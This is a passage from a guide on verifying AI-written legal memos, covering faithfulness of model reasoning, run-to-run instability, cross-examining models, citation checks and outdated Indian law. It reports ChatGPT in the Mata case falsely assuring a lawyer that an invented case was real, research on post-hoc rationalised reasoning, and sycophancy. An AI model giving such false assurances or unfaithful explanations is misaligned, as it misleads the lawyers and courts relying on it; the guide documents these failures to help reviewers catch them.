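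GPT-5.4's analysis of *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, contains a vague conclusion. The model wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful", then carried on to the later steps. Under the test, an unlawful interference is already a violation, so the model should have either stopped there or explained why it was continuing. A reviewer could see this from the four steps and the answer alone. The Court itself accepted that the interference had a legal basis, partly because nobody disputed it, which the model had no way of knowing. A reviewer who checks only that each heading is present would pass this analysis, so the procedure requires a conclusion on every rule.

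### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model may not have reached its conclusion by the steps written in its memo, though a lawyer may assume it did when the memo is well ordered. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes one kind of unfaithful reasoning, post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model arrives at an answer first and then generates an explanation for it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier research found that unfaithful reasoning is also frequent in natural settings, not just in experiments that plant a misleading hint.

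Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this for legal authorities. They gave seven freely downloadable models the facts of a case and told them to name the authority they relied on. Then they kept the facts and swapped the authority. Suppose prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model might first decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. If the article matters to the answer, the verdict should often change.

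The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed much less often, in 30% to 77% of human rights and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model. Some of those changes had nothing to do with the authority. When the researchers reworded the human rights question without changing its meaning, five of the models changed their verdicts in 14% to 23% of cases.

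An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. The fairest comparison comes from confidentiality agreements, where Sadhu and colleagues picked out 12 examples per model in which swapping the contractual obligation reversed the right answer. Each model changed its verdict in only six to eight of the 12. Some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes about the contract, the samples are tiny, and the models were fairly small and included none of the leading commercial systems. Still, the results are enough to show that a memo naming the right statute should not be taken as evidence that the model applied it.

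The reasonableness check tests whether the written steps support the conclusion, so it is still useful when the model did not follow those steps itself. The lawyer will rely on the written argument, and an opponent or a judge will attack it. But the steps are not evidence of anything beyond the argument itself. The model may not have weighed an alternative that the memo rejects, and it may not have looked for counterarguments if the memo contains none.

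The changed-fact step can test the model as well as the memo. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be more self-consistent, describes a similar method, in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes as the reasoning implies. A lawyer can do this by asking the model the question again in a new chat, with the seller's second house added to the facts. If the new memo still concludes that the court may refuse because of hardship, the model probably did not reach its answer by applying the written rule. But one run of each version is not enough to tell, because the answer may change or stay the same by chance.

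### Running the question again

Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often models' legal conclusions change. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model change the names and summarise the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked three leading models of the time which party should win, 20 times per question, with the randomness setting at zero.

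Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Setting randomness to zero does not remove every source of variation, possibly because companies spread requests over many machines that do the arithmetic in slightly different ways. All three models are now old, and the questions were hard enough to divide experienced judges, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current system would perform on a routine point.

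A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had only weighed the arguments differently. Both answers would pass the reasonableness check, so a lawyer who ran the question once would see a sound memo and no sign that the next run might favour the other side. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning. The lawyer can compare the two memos, find where they diverge, and treat that point as unsettled until she can resolve it from the sources.

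Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. With only a few runs it may be luck. If a model favours one side 70% of the time, the chance that three independent runs all agree is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. For five runs it is 17%.

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but a model can also make the same mistake every time. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 447 of the 500 questions, yet its answers matched the court's decision only 52.9% of the time. Even if all those matches were among the 447 stable questions, the model would have disagreed with the court on about 40% of them. In cases this close, disagreeing with the court is not a plain error like misquoting a statute, but the figures show that stability is weak evidence of correctness.

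Asking another company's model does not remove the problem. The three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time and with the courts 46% to 54% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may have learned from similar legal texts, or that the summaries may have favoured one side. A lawyer faces both risks. Several models may all state an old rule if parliament changed it after most of their training text appeared. If the lawyer's summary of the facts is slanted, every model will start from the same slant.

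Rewording the question tests something different from repeating it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which studied models that grade other text, found that a model can become more consistent on one of these tests while becoming less consistent on the other. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that, across 25 such models, self-agreement was lower on all four tasks when the request was reworded than when the wording stayed the same. A lawyer who wants to know whether the wording matters should therefore first repeat the original question to see how much the answer varies anyway.

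*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) showed that slightly rewording a question can produce very different conclusions from a language model. A US federal judge had suggested that such models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words, in a case about whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. The researchers put 138 similar insurance scenarios to 15 models, wording each scenario nine ways. One wording asked for an answer of "yes or no", another asked for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policy covered the loss. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with those of people who had judged the same scenarios.

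Some of the wordings contained double negatives, which confuse people too. Most of the models were small or old (the best known was GPT-4), and they had no chance to reason, because the researchers measured only whether "yes" or "no" was the more likely first word. The result is a reason to test the wording, but it can't be used to estimate how often wording will matter in a full memo.

For the Indian memo, a good way to reword the question is to ask it as if the lawyer acted for the seller. Models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), but the conclusion about what the court may do should not depend on who is asking. The lawyer in *Mata* instead began by telling ChatGPT to argue that the time limit had paused, and later asked for cases in which courts had said so.

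Each repeat or rewording needs a new chat, because an answer is not independent if the model's earlier answer is in the same chat. It also helps to choose the wordings beforehand and keep every answer. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit a model's sensitivity to wording. A lawyer who hopes for a particular answer can also unintentionally choose wording that produces it.

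### Asking the model about its own answer

Many lawyers check a memo by questioning the model that wrote it. In *Cross-Examine Your AI*, Losey (2025) recommends treating the model like an expert witness before trial. The lawyer asks for the basis of each step, the facts that would change the analysis, the weakest assumption and the strongest opposing argument. The lawyer then asks for the whole analysis again in a different structure and looks for contradictions.

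Questions like these can give the reviewer something to check. In one of Losey's hypothetical examples, a model writes a neat timeline for an employment dispute. The lawyer asks which dates are certain and which are inferred, and the model's reply identifies the order of two meetings as a guess. The lawyer then checks the documents. The reply is useful because it points to a place in the record, even if the model's account of its guesswork is made up.

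Losey goes further, claiming that hallucinations, by which he mainly means invented or unsupported content, "collapse under even moderate questioning". He offers hypothetical examples but no measurements. He also tells lawyers to look up every case in a trusted database, and *Mata* shows why that instruction matters more than the questioning.

Steven Schwartz, who researched and wrote the *Mata* brief, asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a nonexistent decision it had described to him, was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT said they were real too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes a further request to see the court's opinion in *Varghese*, and a reply that began "Certainly!"

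ChatGPT produced these assurances the same way it had produced the case. Its description of *Varghese* was already in the conversation, and "yes" was a likely continuation. It could answer without looking the case up. A current chatbot with a search tool might look it up, but then the evidence that the case is real is the page it finds, which the lawyer can open, not the chatbot's statement.

Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. His affidavit of May 25, 2023 suggested that ChatGPT had misled him before he filed the cases or copies of them. In a declaration on June 6, he wrote that he had asked only after the court's order of May 4, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith. Either way, Schwartz had better evidence than ChatGPT's answer, because he had searched for *Varghese*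 himself without finding it, and the airline's lawyers had told the court in March that they could not find it either.

Reading the invented opinions closely would also have exposed problems. The *Varghese* text begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes Anish Varghese's claim that an airline denied him boarding on an overbooked flight. It puts his bankruptcy under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code in one place and Chapter 13 in another, without explanation, and ends before reaching a conclusion. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. A reviewer could have found most of this from the text alone before the firm sent the opinions to the court on April 25. Newer models write more coherently, so an invented opinion today may contain no such clues.

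Mishra and colleagues also tested a general request to self-correct. They gave their civil procedure questions to two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B. Compared with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, a prompting method called Self-Correct lowered Gemini's accuracy from 63.3% to 61.5% and Llama's from 53.7% to 48.6%. Adding definitions of common errors to the ordinary prompt raised accuracy slightly, to 64.5% and 57.1%. The differences are small and the models are weak by current standards, but the results suggest that a lawyer is better off asking a specific question, such as which elements of the readiness rule the memo has applied, than asking the model to check its work. The lawyer can check the answer to a specific question against the memo.

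Losey also suggests asking the model to rate its confidence in each part of the analysis. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme distinguish confidence, how certain a model is of a single answer, from stability, how much its answers vary over many runs. A model can give an answer with high confidence and reverse it on the next run. The model generates a rating such as "90% confident" the same way it generates the rest of a memo, and ChatGPT's statements about *Varghese* expressed no doubt.

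A firm can check whether its own system's confidence ratings track accuracy by asking for them when it builds a failure profile. If about nine in ten answers rated at 90% are correct, and clearly fewer of those rated at 60%, the ratings can help the firm decide which parts of a memo to verify first. With 50 test questions, there may be only about ten answers at each level, which is enough to show only whether the ratings are badly wrong.

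## Second stage: checking the sources and the facts

The reviewer now checks the premises they took as given in the first stage, starting with the cited sources and the case record. Searching for later changes in the law, or for authorities the memo missed, is a separate job that comes afterwards.

### One row for each proposition

The reviewer turns the list of premises from the first stage into a table with one proposition per row and columns for the claim, the source, the pincite (the exact page or paragraph) and the result of the check.

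A single sentence may need several rows. Suppose a memo says, "Courts have refused specific performance where the seller would lose his only home, as this seller would." The reviewer needs a judgment to check what courts have done, and a document from the case to check what this seller would lose. If both claims share a row, the reviewer may find the judgment, mark the row as correct and never look for the document.

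A claim without a source still gets a row, and the reviewer must either find a source or remove the claim. The reviewer also needs to mark unchecked rows in the result column, because a colleague may read a blank cell as a pass. In *Checklists and Workflows for AI-Assisted Legal Research*, Diaz advises researchers to record which sources they verified and how, and which they did not and why.

### Five checks on each citation

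A US case citation contains several details, any of which can be wrong while the rest are right. Liu and colleagues give the example of *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*'s second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993.

The Princeton researchers sorted the errors they saw in court filings into five types: a non-existent citation, a mismatched case name, an incorrect pincite, an altered quotation, and a misrepresentation of what the case says. One citation can contain several of these errors. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Lexis is preparing labels for suspected fakes in its database, and its list of error types is similar but leaves out incorrect pincites.

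A reviewer can look for all five types by answering these questions in order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Do the name, court, date and reference belong to the same decision?
3. Is the quotation exact?
4. Is the pincite right?
5. Does the passage, read in context, support the proposition?

Checking in this order saves work because a reviewer can't compare a quotation until they have the right judgment, and finding the quotation usually shows which page it is on.

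The reviewer looks up each cited case in a legal database to see whether it exists. In a Nevada lawsuit, *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case. CourtListener's free lookup tool for US cases accepts about fifty pages of text, picks out the citations and returns the matching opinion for each one it finds (Lissner, 2024, *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*).

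A "found" result means only that the database has something under that reference, and in rare cases that is not a real decision. When Judge Castel sanctioned the *Mata* lawyers in June 2023, he attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis at first included its full text and added links to the citations inside it. Within a few days, they replaced the text with an image of the opinion. The reviewer therefore has to open the result and confirm that it is the court's own decision.

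The next step is to compare the name, court and date in the memo with those on the decision. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, the plaintiff's lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.*, supposedly a Pennsylvania decision of March 27, 2019, with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided one day later, so checking only the number and the year would not have revealed the error.

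A mismatch doesn't prove that a model invented the citation. Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022. One brief listed *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216 of its series instead of volume 276. Searching for the case name as well as the number will usually resolve such a mismatch. A decision can also have two correct citations because different publishers print it in different books, as Free Law Project's *Citation Crosswalk for Parallel Citations* explains. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case, is both 576 U.S. 644 and 135 S. Ct. 2584.

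Once the details match, the reviewer has the right judgment but still has to check what it contains. The quickest way to start is to search its text for the quotation. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff attributed a quotation about courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it.

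Smaller changes are harder to spot. To make test examples, Liu and colleagues replaced a word or two in real quotations with synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". The reviewer also has to compare the whole quotation with the source, because some of it may be genuine. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, sanctioned two immigration lawyers over their briefs. One problem was a quotation from an earlier immigration case, part of which did not appear in that case's opinion.

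An exact quotation can still mislead if it comes from a dissent or from the judge's summary of a losing argument, or if it stops just before an exception. Where the memo paraphrases, the reviewer has no exact wording to search for and has to look for the point on the cited page.

That makes the pincite important. Liu and colleagues give an example of a wrong one, changing 830 F.3d at 514 to 830 F.3d at 511. Both pages are in the same opinion, so a reader has to open page 511 to notice the error. An error this small is often clerical. One of the older briefs, for example, cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for a point on page 68. A missing pincite is more worrying, because a writer who had read the passage would normally know where it was. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, a lawyer left the pincites out, and a federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard case citations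 without them.

After following a correct pincite to the passage, the reviewer still needs to check whether the passage supports the claim. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, the defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is a real Pennsylvania case and the reference is correct, but the case does not address that point.

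Often the source is on the right subject but the claim is broader than the source supports. One brief in the Princeton dataset said that "these rules" could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge (dismissing a worker as punishment). The altered version said that no private policy of any kind could support such a claim under Kansas law. A reviewer who checks only whether the source is about retaliatory discharge would approve both versions. The reviewer needs to read enough of the judgment to know who is speaking in the passage, what facts the court was considering, and whether the point was part of its holding.

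Two careful readers will usually agree about this. When a second, senior author reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations in the dataset, the two authors agreed on 95% of them and considered the rest borderline. But the researchers intended those statements to be wrong, and readers may disagree more about a memo that only slightly overstates what a case held.

### What a link shows

Many research tools link each claim to a real judgment, which can make the answer look as if someone has already checked it. A working link answers only the first of the five questions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can expose a non-existent citation or a mismatched name, but detecting the other three types of error requires the text of the opinion.

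The link may not lead to the case in the memo. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked an invented case to a real case with the same reference. A lawyer who clicks such a link sees a genuine judgment and has to notice that the parties are different.

A 2026 Ontario case shows what can happen when a lawyer doesn't read the judgments he cites. *AI Is Great* (Mukherjee-Gothi, 2026) describes *RSR Road Surface Recycling v. Bonnechere Excavating*, in which a lawyer used AI to write parts of a factum (a written argument). He confirmed that the cases existed but did not read them. The other side could not find a quoted passage in the Court of Appeal decision cited for it. The judge then found that the factum also misstated the law in another case, and she refused to rely on the factum.

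Even a more careful lookup of the citations would not have caught the errors in the factum filed in *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (Ontario Superior Court of Justice, 2026). Every citation correctly referred to a real case on CanLII, Canada's free legal database, but seven paragraphs of the factum contained quotations that Justice Myers could not find in those cases. In one quotation, the first sentence resembled a sentence in the judgment and the rest was made up. Two warning signs were that none of the citations had a paragraph number and that two of the quotations named the wrong judge.

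The lawyer in *Kapahi* denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading. Myers called AI the most obvious explanation but made no finding, and referred the matter to the Law Society of Ontario. A reviewer's job is the same whether a person or an AI made up the words.

In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit learned that an unlicensed writer had chosen the cases and that no licensed attorney had read them. *The Weekly Inference*, the law firm Steptoe's column on AI, quotes the court as saying that a competent attorney who has checked that the citations are real and roughly on point "must also read and reason".

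### Checking the facts

A memo can state the law correctly but apply it to events that did not happen. Courts object to invented facts too. The Daily Journal's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* quotes a federal court as saying there is no room for "fake, hallucinated case citations, facts, or law".

The reviewer traces each fact to a document or a piece of testimony in the case record and notes the page, just as for a judgment. They have to compare the memo with the record, not with the prompt. If the lawyer typed the wrong contract date into the chat, the memo will repeat it and match the prompt.

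Context matters here as much as in a judgment. A statement in a transcript may appear only in a lawyer's question, to which the witness may have answered no. A statement can also be in the record without being established. If the seller in the Indian example swears that his family has no other home, his affidavit is evidence of that, but the buyer may be able to contradict it with a land register. The result column should therefore show who asserted the fact and whether anyone disputes it.

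Some facts in a memo have no source because the model assumed them. Suppose the Indian memo says that the buyer can pay the whole price because a bank has approved a loan. If the bank's letter is for a loan of only 80% of the price, the model has assumed that the buyer can pay the rest. A reviewer would find this by checking the amount in the letter, but would miss it by checking only that the bank approved a loan.

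A model can also merge two facts into one. The buyer wrote to the seller twice, but a memo might describe a single letter with the date of the first and the wording of the second. A reviewer who traces each detail separately will find both in the record and may miss the error. The reviewer can catch it by checking that one document contains everything the memo attributes to it.

The table has no row for a fact that the memo left out. To find omitted facts, the reviewer has to go through the record and mark each important fact that the memo does not use. Diaz's planning worksheet can help. It has one line for known facts and another for facts that are missing, unclear or assumed. Diaz designed it for use before the research begins, which is also a good time for the reviewer to fill it in, because a list made after reading the memo may have the same gaps.

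### When a source cannot be found

If a search finds no match for a case, the case may be invented, or the database may just not have it. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten.

Most of the missing citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, often to decisions never printed in an official series. CourtListener may have such a decision without listing its Westlaw number. The missing citations may therefore be consistent with a claim by Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, that the database covers more than 99.9% of precedential US case law.

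Recent cases have a similar problem. In *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, Palin (2026) explains that CourtListener copies new decisions from court websites almost immediately, but a decision has no volume or page number until a publisher prints it. Free Law Project has to scan the books to get those numbers for decisions since 2018. It had scanned over 200,000 pages by April 2026 and hoped to reach 2.5 million by the autumn.

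McAlister found in *Missing Decisions* that even the paid databases Westlaw and Lexis lack significant numbers of federal appellate decisions. PACER, the official federal system, charges ten cents a page, and no research platform can afford to buy everything in it, according to Free Law Project's *I can't find something when I search CourtListener. Help?*.

If a lookup fails, the reviewer should try the parties' names, the court's own case number, and another database. In the Princeton tests, a GPT-5 agent looked up *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, and found nothing under that number on CourtListener. Google Scholar had no result either, but a web search turned up a later federal court document that cited the case, and the agent correctly concluded that the case was real.

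A mention in a later decision is good evidence that a case exists only if the reviewer reads the mention, because the court may have mentioned the case only to say that it is fake. By June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications. If the reviewer still can't find the case, they can't say whether it exists, but they don't need to, because a lawyer who can't obtain a judgment can't check what it held and should not rely on it.

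Page citations can be hard to check even when the database has the case. One brief cited pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, which begins on page 599. The GPT-5 agent first searched for page 608 as if the case began there, and got "not found". It then located the opinion and confirmed both quotations, but it could not confirm the cited pages because CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. Overall, 19.9% of the opinions the researchers' agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. CourtListener also does not show whether a decision is still good law.

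Canadian lawyers can check sources more easily. CanLII covers every jurisdiction in the country and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Canadian courts also issue "neutral" citations, which don't depend on a publisher. The citation for *Kapahi*, 2026 ONSC 1438, consists of the year, the court and a number, and the judgment has numbered paragraphs. A lawyer can therefore give an exact pincite as soon as the decision is out, and it will be the same in every copy. Only about 20 US states issue neutral citations.

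Canadian courts expect more of lawyers and litigants as a result. An Ontario tribunal wrote in 2025 that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues say a US court could not reasonably assume that checking is this easy. Since December 2024, Ontario has also required anyone who files a factum in a civil case to certify that its authorities are authentic. The Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 384/24)* (2024) notes that authorities on CanLII are presumed authentic unless there is evidence against it. That presumption doesn't cover what a lawyer claims a judgment says, so it would not have exposed the quotations in *Kapahi*.

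CanLII also has gaps, mostly in older cases. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London lists CanLII's Ontario Court of Appeal collection as complete from June 1994, with only selected decisions before that. A failed search is therefore strong evidence that a 2015 decision of that court is invented, but weak evidence that a 1975 decision is.

### The table for the Indian memo

The Indian memo, with the added paragraph on readiness and willingness, gives the reviewer seven propositions to check. In this invented example, every judgment exists, every quotation matches, and the facts are in the record:

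| Claim | Source | Pincite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer must be ready and willing to perform | Judgment A | Para. 9 | Supported; the court applied this rule to the buyer |
| The court has a discretion, even once the buyer has proved the contract | Judgment B | Para. 14 | Supported; quotation exact |
| Hardship to the seller is a ground for refusal | Judgment C | Para. 22 | Supported; the court refused the order for this reason |
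| The parties made the contract in 2021 | Contract | Page 1 | Date matches |
| A bank has approved a loan for the price | Bank's letter | Page 1 | Amount equals the full price |
| The buyer twice asked the seller to complete the sale | Buyer's two letters | Page 1 of each | Both ask for completion |
| The seller's family lives on the land and has no other home | Seller's affidavit | Para. 6 | Seller says so; buyer does not dispute it |

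The reviewer also reads the record for facts the memo left out and finds none that matter. The conclusion that the court may refuse the order needs no source of its own, because the first stage showed that it follows from these seven propositions.

The memo passes this check because the reviewer has read every source it cites and found no errors. However, all three judgments date from before 2018, and the reviewer has not yet looked for later law.

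## Second stage: checking the law itself

The Indian memo's sources are real, but its main rule is out of date. In 2018, three years before the parties made their contract, India's Parliament removed the courts' discretion to refuse specific performance. The reviewer could not have learned this from the older judgments the memo cites.

### How real sources can lead to the wrong law

An amended statute is only one cause of this kind of error. A long dispute over two 1997 agreements to sell land in what is now Telangana shows others. The trial court refused the buyer specific performance, the Telangana High Court granted most of it in 2021, and the Supreme Court refused it in August 2022. According to LiveLaw (2022), the Supreme Court also held that the 2018 amendment does not apply to earlier transactions.

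In November 2024 the Supreme Court recalled (withdrew) that judgment. Chief Justice Chandrachud, writing for three judges in *M/s Siddamsetty Infra Projects Pvt. Ltd. Versus Katta Sujatha Reddy & Ors* (2024), found that the earlier bench had overlooked a phrase in the contract and misidentified the parties to a 1994 agreement. A lawyer can still find the 2022 judgment and quote it accurately, but it no longer has legal force.

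A memo can also present a judge's remark as a holding. Chandrachud wrote that the 2022 decision was wrong "even assuming" that specific performance was still discretionary in older suits. He assumed the point for the sake of argument and did not decide it. Yet Bar and Bench's *2018 amendments to Specific Relief Act retrospective* reported that the Court had held the amendments retrospective. A model that retrieves the news report instead of the judgment will repeat the mistake and cite a real page for it.

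A ruling's weight also depends on which court issued it. A Supreme Court holding binds every court in India, while a High Court's ruling binds the lower courts in its own territory and is only persuasive elsewhere. A memo for a case in Delhi that relies on the Telangana ruling should therefore say that a Delhi court is free to disagree.

An accurate statement of a rule can mislead if it leaves out an exception. Section 14(d) of the Specific Relief Act, for instance, bars courts from ordering performance of a contract that is "determinable" (broadly, one that a party is free to end). In a 2026 appeal in the Delhi High Court, one side argued that its agreements were not inherently determinable, citing a 2025 Supreme Court decision. A memo on those agreements that omitted section 14(d) would have missed the point in dispute.

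Finally, a memo may omit authority that contradicts it, sometimes because the tool had no access to that authority. In a June 2026 Law Society Gazette article by Goodman, Alex Smith of the software company iManage warns that models may not be able to reach all the relevant case law. Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that this is the biggest risk with AI. His firm's own model is not connected to the main legal databases, so it refers legal questions to the firm's research page.

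### The procedure

1. Read the statute as it stood on the date that matters for the dispute.
2. Trace what later courts and legislatures have done to each cited case and to the rule it applied.
3. Read an independent account of the subject, such as a current treatise.
4. Search for authority that supports the opposite conclusion.
5. Compare the facts of the leading cases with the client's.
6. Where the law is unsettled, check that the memo says so.

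For the second step, the reviewer can use a citator, a database feature that lists the later decisions citing a case and flags any that overrule it. However, it may not flag the judgments cited in the Indian memo, because no court overruled them. Parliament changed the statute they applied, so the reviewer also has to trace changes to the statute.

The reviewer consults an independent source before searching further, because searching for the memo's own terms, such as "discretion" and "hardship", leads back to judgments under the old law. A treatise on Indian contract remedies published since 2018 should describe the amendment in its chapter on specific performance, whatever words the memo used.

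Sorting the results by date would not solve this problem. In October 2025 the Supreme Court restored an order for specific performance in a case about a 2010 agreement. Verdictum quotes the judges as calling specific performance "discretionary relief". A memo could cite that judgment accurately within a year of its publication and still be wrong about a contract made in 2021.

In the fourth step, the reviewer writes the opposite of the memo's conclusion, "the court must order the seller to complete", and looks for legal support for it. A search for "specific performance mandatory" quickly leads to the amendment. If a thorough search finds nothing, that is some evidence for the memo, and the reviewer should record the databases and search terms they used.

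### Reading the statute on the right date

Before the amendment, section 10 of the Specific Relief Act allowed a court to enforce certain contracts "in the discretion of the court". *The Specific Relief Amendment* (Chatterjee, 2025) reproduces the new text, under which specific performance "shall be enforced by the Court" subject to sections 11(2), 14 and 16. Parliament also removed the old section 20, which had set out the discretion and listed hardship to the seller as a reason to refuse. The new section 20 instead covers a buyer's right to have someone else perform the contract and to recover the cost.

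The commencement date is easy to get wrong. The header on the Indian Kanoon database's copy of the Parliament of India's *The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act, 2018* gives the date as 1 August 2018, the day the official Gazette published the Act. But section 1(2) leaves the date to the government, which set it at 1 October 2018 in a notification issued on 19 September, according to LiveLaw's *The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act, 2018*. A lawyer who trusted the header would apply the new rule to a contract made that August.

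Official sources need checking too. India Code, the government's database, marks its record of *The Specific Relief Act, 1963* as last updated on 7 January 2019. A footnote in the copy on Casemine, a private database, shows that Parliament extended the Act to Jammu and Kashmir from 31 October 2019. Anyone dealing with land there would need to know about that change. The Supreme Court's 2024 judgment also mistakenly calls the 2018 amendment the "2008 amendment" in one place. The safest course is to read the amending Act and the notification, then look for any amendments since.

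The reviewer also has to decide which date matters. It could be when the parties made the contract, when the seller broke it, when the buyer sued or when the court gives judgment, and Indian courts have disagreed about this. The choice makes no difference for the memo because the parties made their contract in 2021. All four dates fall after 1 October 2018, so the new section 10 applies.

### Comparing the facts

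Chandrachud and his colleagues decided whether the Telangana buyer was ready and willing to perform, so their judgment is useful for the Indian memo. Section 16(c), which they quote, requires a buyer to prove that he "has always been ready and willing". The judges inferred that this buyer was ready and willing because he had paid nearly 75% of the price within weeks of the agreement. They added that a buyer need not hand over the balance unless a court tells him to.

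Suppose the buyer in the memo has paid only a deposit. He can still rely on the bank loan, but he has to show that he always had the means, so the date of the bank's approval matters as well as the amount. Because the memo left out the word "always", the reviewer had no reason to look at the date when checking the facts.

The Telangana case also depended on a time limit that the memo never mentions. A buyer has three years to sue for specific performance. The period runs from the date the contract set for completion or, if it set none, from when the buyer has notice that the seller refuses to perform. If the 2021 contract had required completion by the end of that year, the buyer's time would have run out in 2024, and nothing else in the memo would matter. The earlier search of the record could not reveal this gap, because the rules that apply determine which facts matter.

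In this example, the bank first approved the loan in 2021 and has renewed it since, so the buyer meets the readiness rule. The contract fixes no completion date and the seller first refused in March 2025, so the buyer has until March 2028 to sue.

A brief can also fail this comparison entirely. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), by the litigators Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, describes a brief that an opponent sent them. The cases were real and the citations were correct, but the arguments rested on assumptions and unproven facts unconnected to the record. The brief also referred to a lawyer's declaration that did not exist. In another matter, an opponent's filings took authorities from Swick and Ganer's earlier briefs and asserted the opposite conclusion.

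Swick and Ganer concluded from the text that an AI tool had written the brief. They were on the other side of the case and do not name it, so an outsider can't check their account. But the fault they describe doesn't depend on who wrote the brief. A reviewer can find it by listing the facts that decided each leading case and writing the client's matching fact beside each one. Several blanks would suggest that the leading case concerns a different kind of dispute.

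### What a correct memo would conclude

The check of the law changes the memo's results as follows:

| Rule | Result for a contract made in 2021 |
|---|---|
| The buyer must be ready and willing to perform | Correct but incomplete: he must always have been ready and willing |
| The court has a discretion, even once the buyer has proved the contract | Wrong since 1 October 2018 |
| Hardship to the seller is a ground for refusal | Wrong since 1 October 2018: it is not among the exceptions |
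| The exceptions in sections 11(2), 14 and 16 | Missing from the memo |
| The three-year limit for suing | Missing from the memo |

A correct memo would begin with the current section 10 and go through the exceptions. Section 11(2) covers contracts that a trustee had no power to make, and this seller is not a trustee. Section 14 excludes contracts that a party may end, that depend on someone's personal skills, or that would need continuous supervision by the court, and an ordinary sale of land is none of these. It also excludes a buyer who has already had someone else perform the contract. Section 16 bars buyers who have broken the contract's essential terms or were not ready and willing to perform the contract, and nothing in the record suggests either.

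The memo should therefore conclude that the court must order the seller to complete if the buyer proves the contract and his readiness and sues in time. The loss of the seller's only home does not change that. The original memo concluded that the court may refuse, and a buyer who relied on it might have accepted a refund or a low settlement.

The paragraph on readiness that the reviewer added in the first stage is now the most important one in the memo, because under the new law readiness is the main thing the buyer has to prove. Under the old law, proving readiness removed one obstacle before the court used its discretion.

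### When competent lawyers disagree

The law is less certain for contracts made shortly before the amendment. In the Delhi High Court case *Deepak Gupta versus Ashok Gupta and Ors* (2026), the buyer sued in 2019 over an agreement dated 15 June 2018. If the Indian memo concerned a contract and a suit with those dates, the reviewer would have to decide whether the amendment applies.

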